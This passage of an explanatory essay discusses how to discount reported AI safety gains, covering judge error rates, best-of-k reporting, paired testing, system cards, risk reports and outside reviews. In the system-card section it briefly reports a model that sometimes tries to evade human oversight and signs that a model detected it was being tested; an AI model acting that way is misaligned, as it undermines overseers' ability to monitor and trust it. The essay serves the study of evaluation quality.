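and about a third of the flagged answers are harmless. Now suppose a new method makes the model more polite, so that the judge flags only 1% of harmless answers. The measured rate falls to 4.6%, a gain of nearly a point, although the model gives just as many harmful answers as before.

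Many safety claims also concern the worst case, and an average doesn't show how bad that can be. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with privacy. Suppose an attacker can tell exactly which records in a group were used for training, but the group makes up only 10% of the data and the attacker guesses at random for the rest. The attacker correctly identifies 55% of the training records and wrongly flags 45% of the records outside the training set. The attack looks weak on average, even though everyone in the group has completely lost their privacy.

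Dataset condensation can leak whether a particular image was in the training set even when the average attack advantage is low. To show this, researchers built two training sets that differed by a single image, and an attacker could tell every time which of the two a model had come from.

### Discounting a small gain

Suppose a safety method reduces the number of harmful answers from 20 to 16 in tests of 500 prompts. The rate falls from 4.0% to 3.2%, a reported gain of 0.8 points. If the two tests used different prompts, the standard error of the gain is

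√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.032 × 0.968 / 500) = 0.012

or about 1.2 points. A reader who takes the gain at face value ignores the fact that the noise is larger than the gain.

A better estimate also uses what we know about similar methods. Suppose that true gains in this area are centred on zero and have a standard deviation τ of 0.5 points, so that most methods change the rate by less than half a point in either direction. If s is the standard error and both distributions follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

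measured gain × τ² / (τ² + s²) = 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.44) = 0.12

The method probably prevents about one harmful answer in 800, not one in 125. The chance that it helps at all is about 60%.

The publication filter doesn't change this estimate. Among all projects that ran one test and measured a gain of exactly 0.8 points, the true gains average 0.12. A filter that removes negative results keeps all of these projects, so their average stays the same. The filter makes the whole literature look too good, but a reader who discounts each gain in this way has already allowed for that. But τ must describe all the methods that people try, so a reader who estimates it from published gains alone will usually discount too little.

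Hidden best-of-k reporting, in which a paper reports only the best of several results without saying so, changes the estimate of the true gain. With five independent tests and no true gain, the best result would average 1.4 points, so a best result of 0.8 points is below the average expected from chance alone.

| How the gain of 0.8 points arose | Best estimate of the true gain (points) |
|---|---|
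| One test, published whatever the result | 0.12 |
| One test, published only if positive | 0.12 |
| Better of two tests | 0.04 |
| Best of five tests | −0.16 |

In the last case the method is more likely to do harm than good. These figures assume that every test uses new prompts. If a team reuses the same 500 prompts, its results will rise and fall together, and hidden attempts will lower the estimate by less.

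Testing both versions of a model on the same prompts can make the comparison much more precise, though. If both answer the same 500 prompts, and the new version fixes four harmful answers without adding any, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points and the estimate rises to roughly 0.5. But four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. If the new version fixes 12 answers and spoils 8 others, the standard error is 0.9 points. Papers should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction, not just the two totals.

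The estimate also depends on τ, the standard deviation of true gains. It rises to 0.33 if τ is 1 point and to 0.59 if τ is 2 points. Someone who thinks the method is unusually promising can use a larger τ, but should be able to give a reason other than the result.

### What developers publish about their own models

Large AI companies publish many of their safety results in system cards, documents that describe how a new model performed in tests. Part of the publication filter doesn't apply to these cards, because a company that has decided to release a model can publish its card even if some scores got worse.

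Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Readers should weigh that absence against the failures that remained, signs that the model had detected it was being tested, and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, which matters because a test that resembles the training material is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in new situations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI also acknowledged in the launch material that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

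Unfavourable results make a document more credible, but they don't show that it is complete. Readers of a system card see the tests the company chose to report and may not know which others it ran. The company also sees test results before deciding which version of a model to release. If it picks the version with the best safety score, that score will be somewhat too high for the same reason as any other best-of-k result, even though the choice may be sensible.

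Listed companies have to publish accounts on a schedule, under common rules that make one year comparable with the next, and outside auditors check them. By contrast, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers risks from Anthropic's models, as practice for possible future obligations under the company's own policy.

Outside reviews bring some of these documents closer to audited accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from models that automate research as very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material, and METR (2026) also issued an updated review, which anticipated changes to the public report.

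Anthropic has also disclosed bad news about itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, covers several embarrassing disclosures, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A report can include a lot of bad news and still omit details that would change a reader's conclusion, such as cases the company's monitoring missed.

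METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Readers can't see the redacted material, but METR states, much as an auditor would, that none of it was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Outside evaluators can also lack the access they need to check a developer's safety claims. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own testing may have been sound, but outsiders could not confirm that.

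System cards and risk reports are therefore better evidence than a collection of papers that contains only winning methods, but weaker evidence than compulsory, audited accounts. Making them compulsory would not solve everything, since company earnings showed a jump at zero even though companies had to report them. As a modest improvement, each company could keep a fixed list of tests and publish every score for each new model. Readers would then notice if the company dropped a test, and it would have to explain why.

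### What should raise or lower trust

Readers should trust a reported gain less when the baseline's score is surprisingly bad. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the attack advantage against a baseline model trained on a random 1% of the data can't exceed 2%, because the model contains no information about the other 99%. A reader who did this calculation would have known, without running any experiment, that the baseline's reported 92.8% could not have come from the same test as the new method's 1.06%. When no such calculation is possible, readers can check whether other papers report a much better score for the same baseline.

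A reported gain is more credible if the method also beats a version of itself that can't have learned what it is supposed to learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in which important parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing a model's knowledge, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

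The check is weaker than it sounds, because one kind of baseline could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but that allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other, useful direction. A second experiment, on artificial data with known features, is more convincing. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A method can therefore score well on a standard measure of quality while mostly failing at its purpose.

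A reported gain deserves little trust if repeating the same evaluation changes the score by more than the gain. In the AxBench replication, the SAE score at layer 31 rose by 0.247 before Arad and colleagues changed anything about the features, which is more than the original average gap of 0.074 between SAEs and difference in means. Researchers should re-run the baseline alongside the new method, with the same prompts and judge, and report how many versions they tried.

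Reported gains are also easier to trust when researchers hold out part of the evaluation while tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on layer 32 of the model and didn't test it on layer 17 until the end. The method worked on both, so tuning to one layer can't explain the whole improvement. A held-out test doesn't replace a test by another team, but it takes little extra work and removes one common source of false gains.

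Readers should also look for what the method made worse. In AxBench, stronger steering always made models follow instructions less well, whichever steering method Wu and colleagues used. A safety method can similarly reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse more requests or write nonsense. Lamsiyah and colleagues set a sensible standard for claims about controlling a model, treating a few successful examples as weak evidence and a better score than a baseline, with side effects measured, as moderate evidence. For strong evidence, they also require that the baseline's settings be chosen equally carefully and that the effect be tested for robustness and persistence.

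How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. If a paper claims only that a method reduces harmful answers on average, a large gain on fresh prompts may be enough, as long as capability and refusals stayed about the same. If it claims that a failure can't happen or that an attacker can't succeed, even a gain of 48 points is not enough. That kind of claim requires a proof whose assumptions hold in practice, or at least a determined search for failures by people who want to find one.
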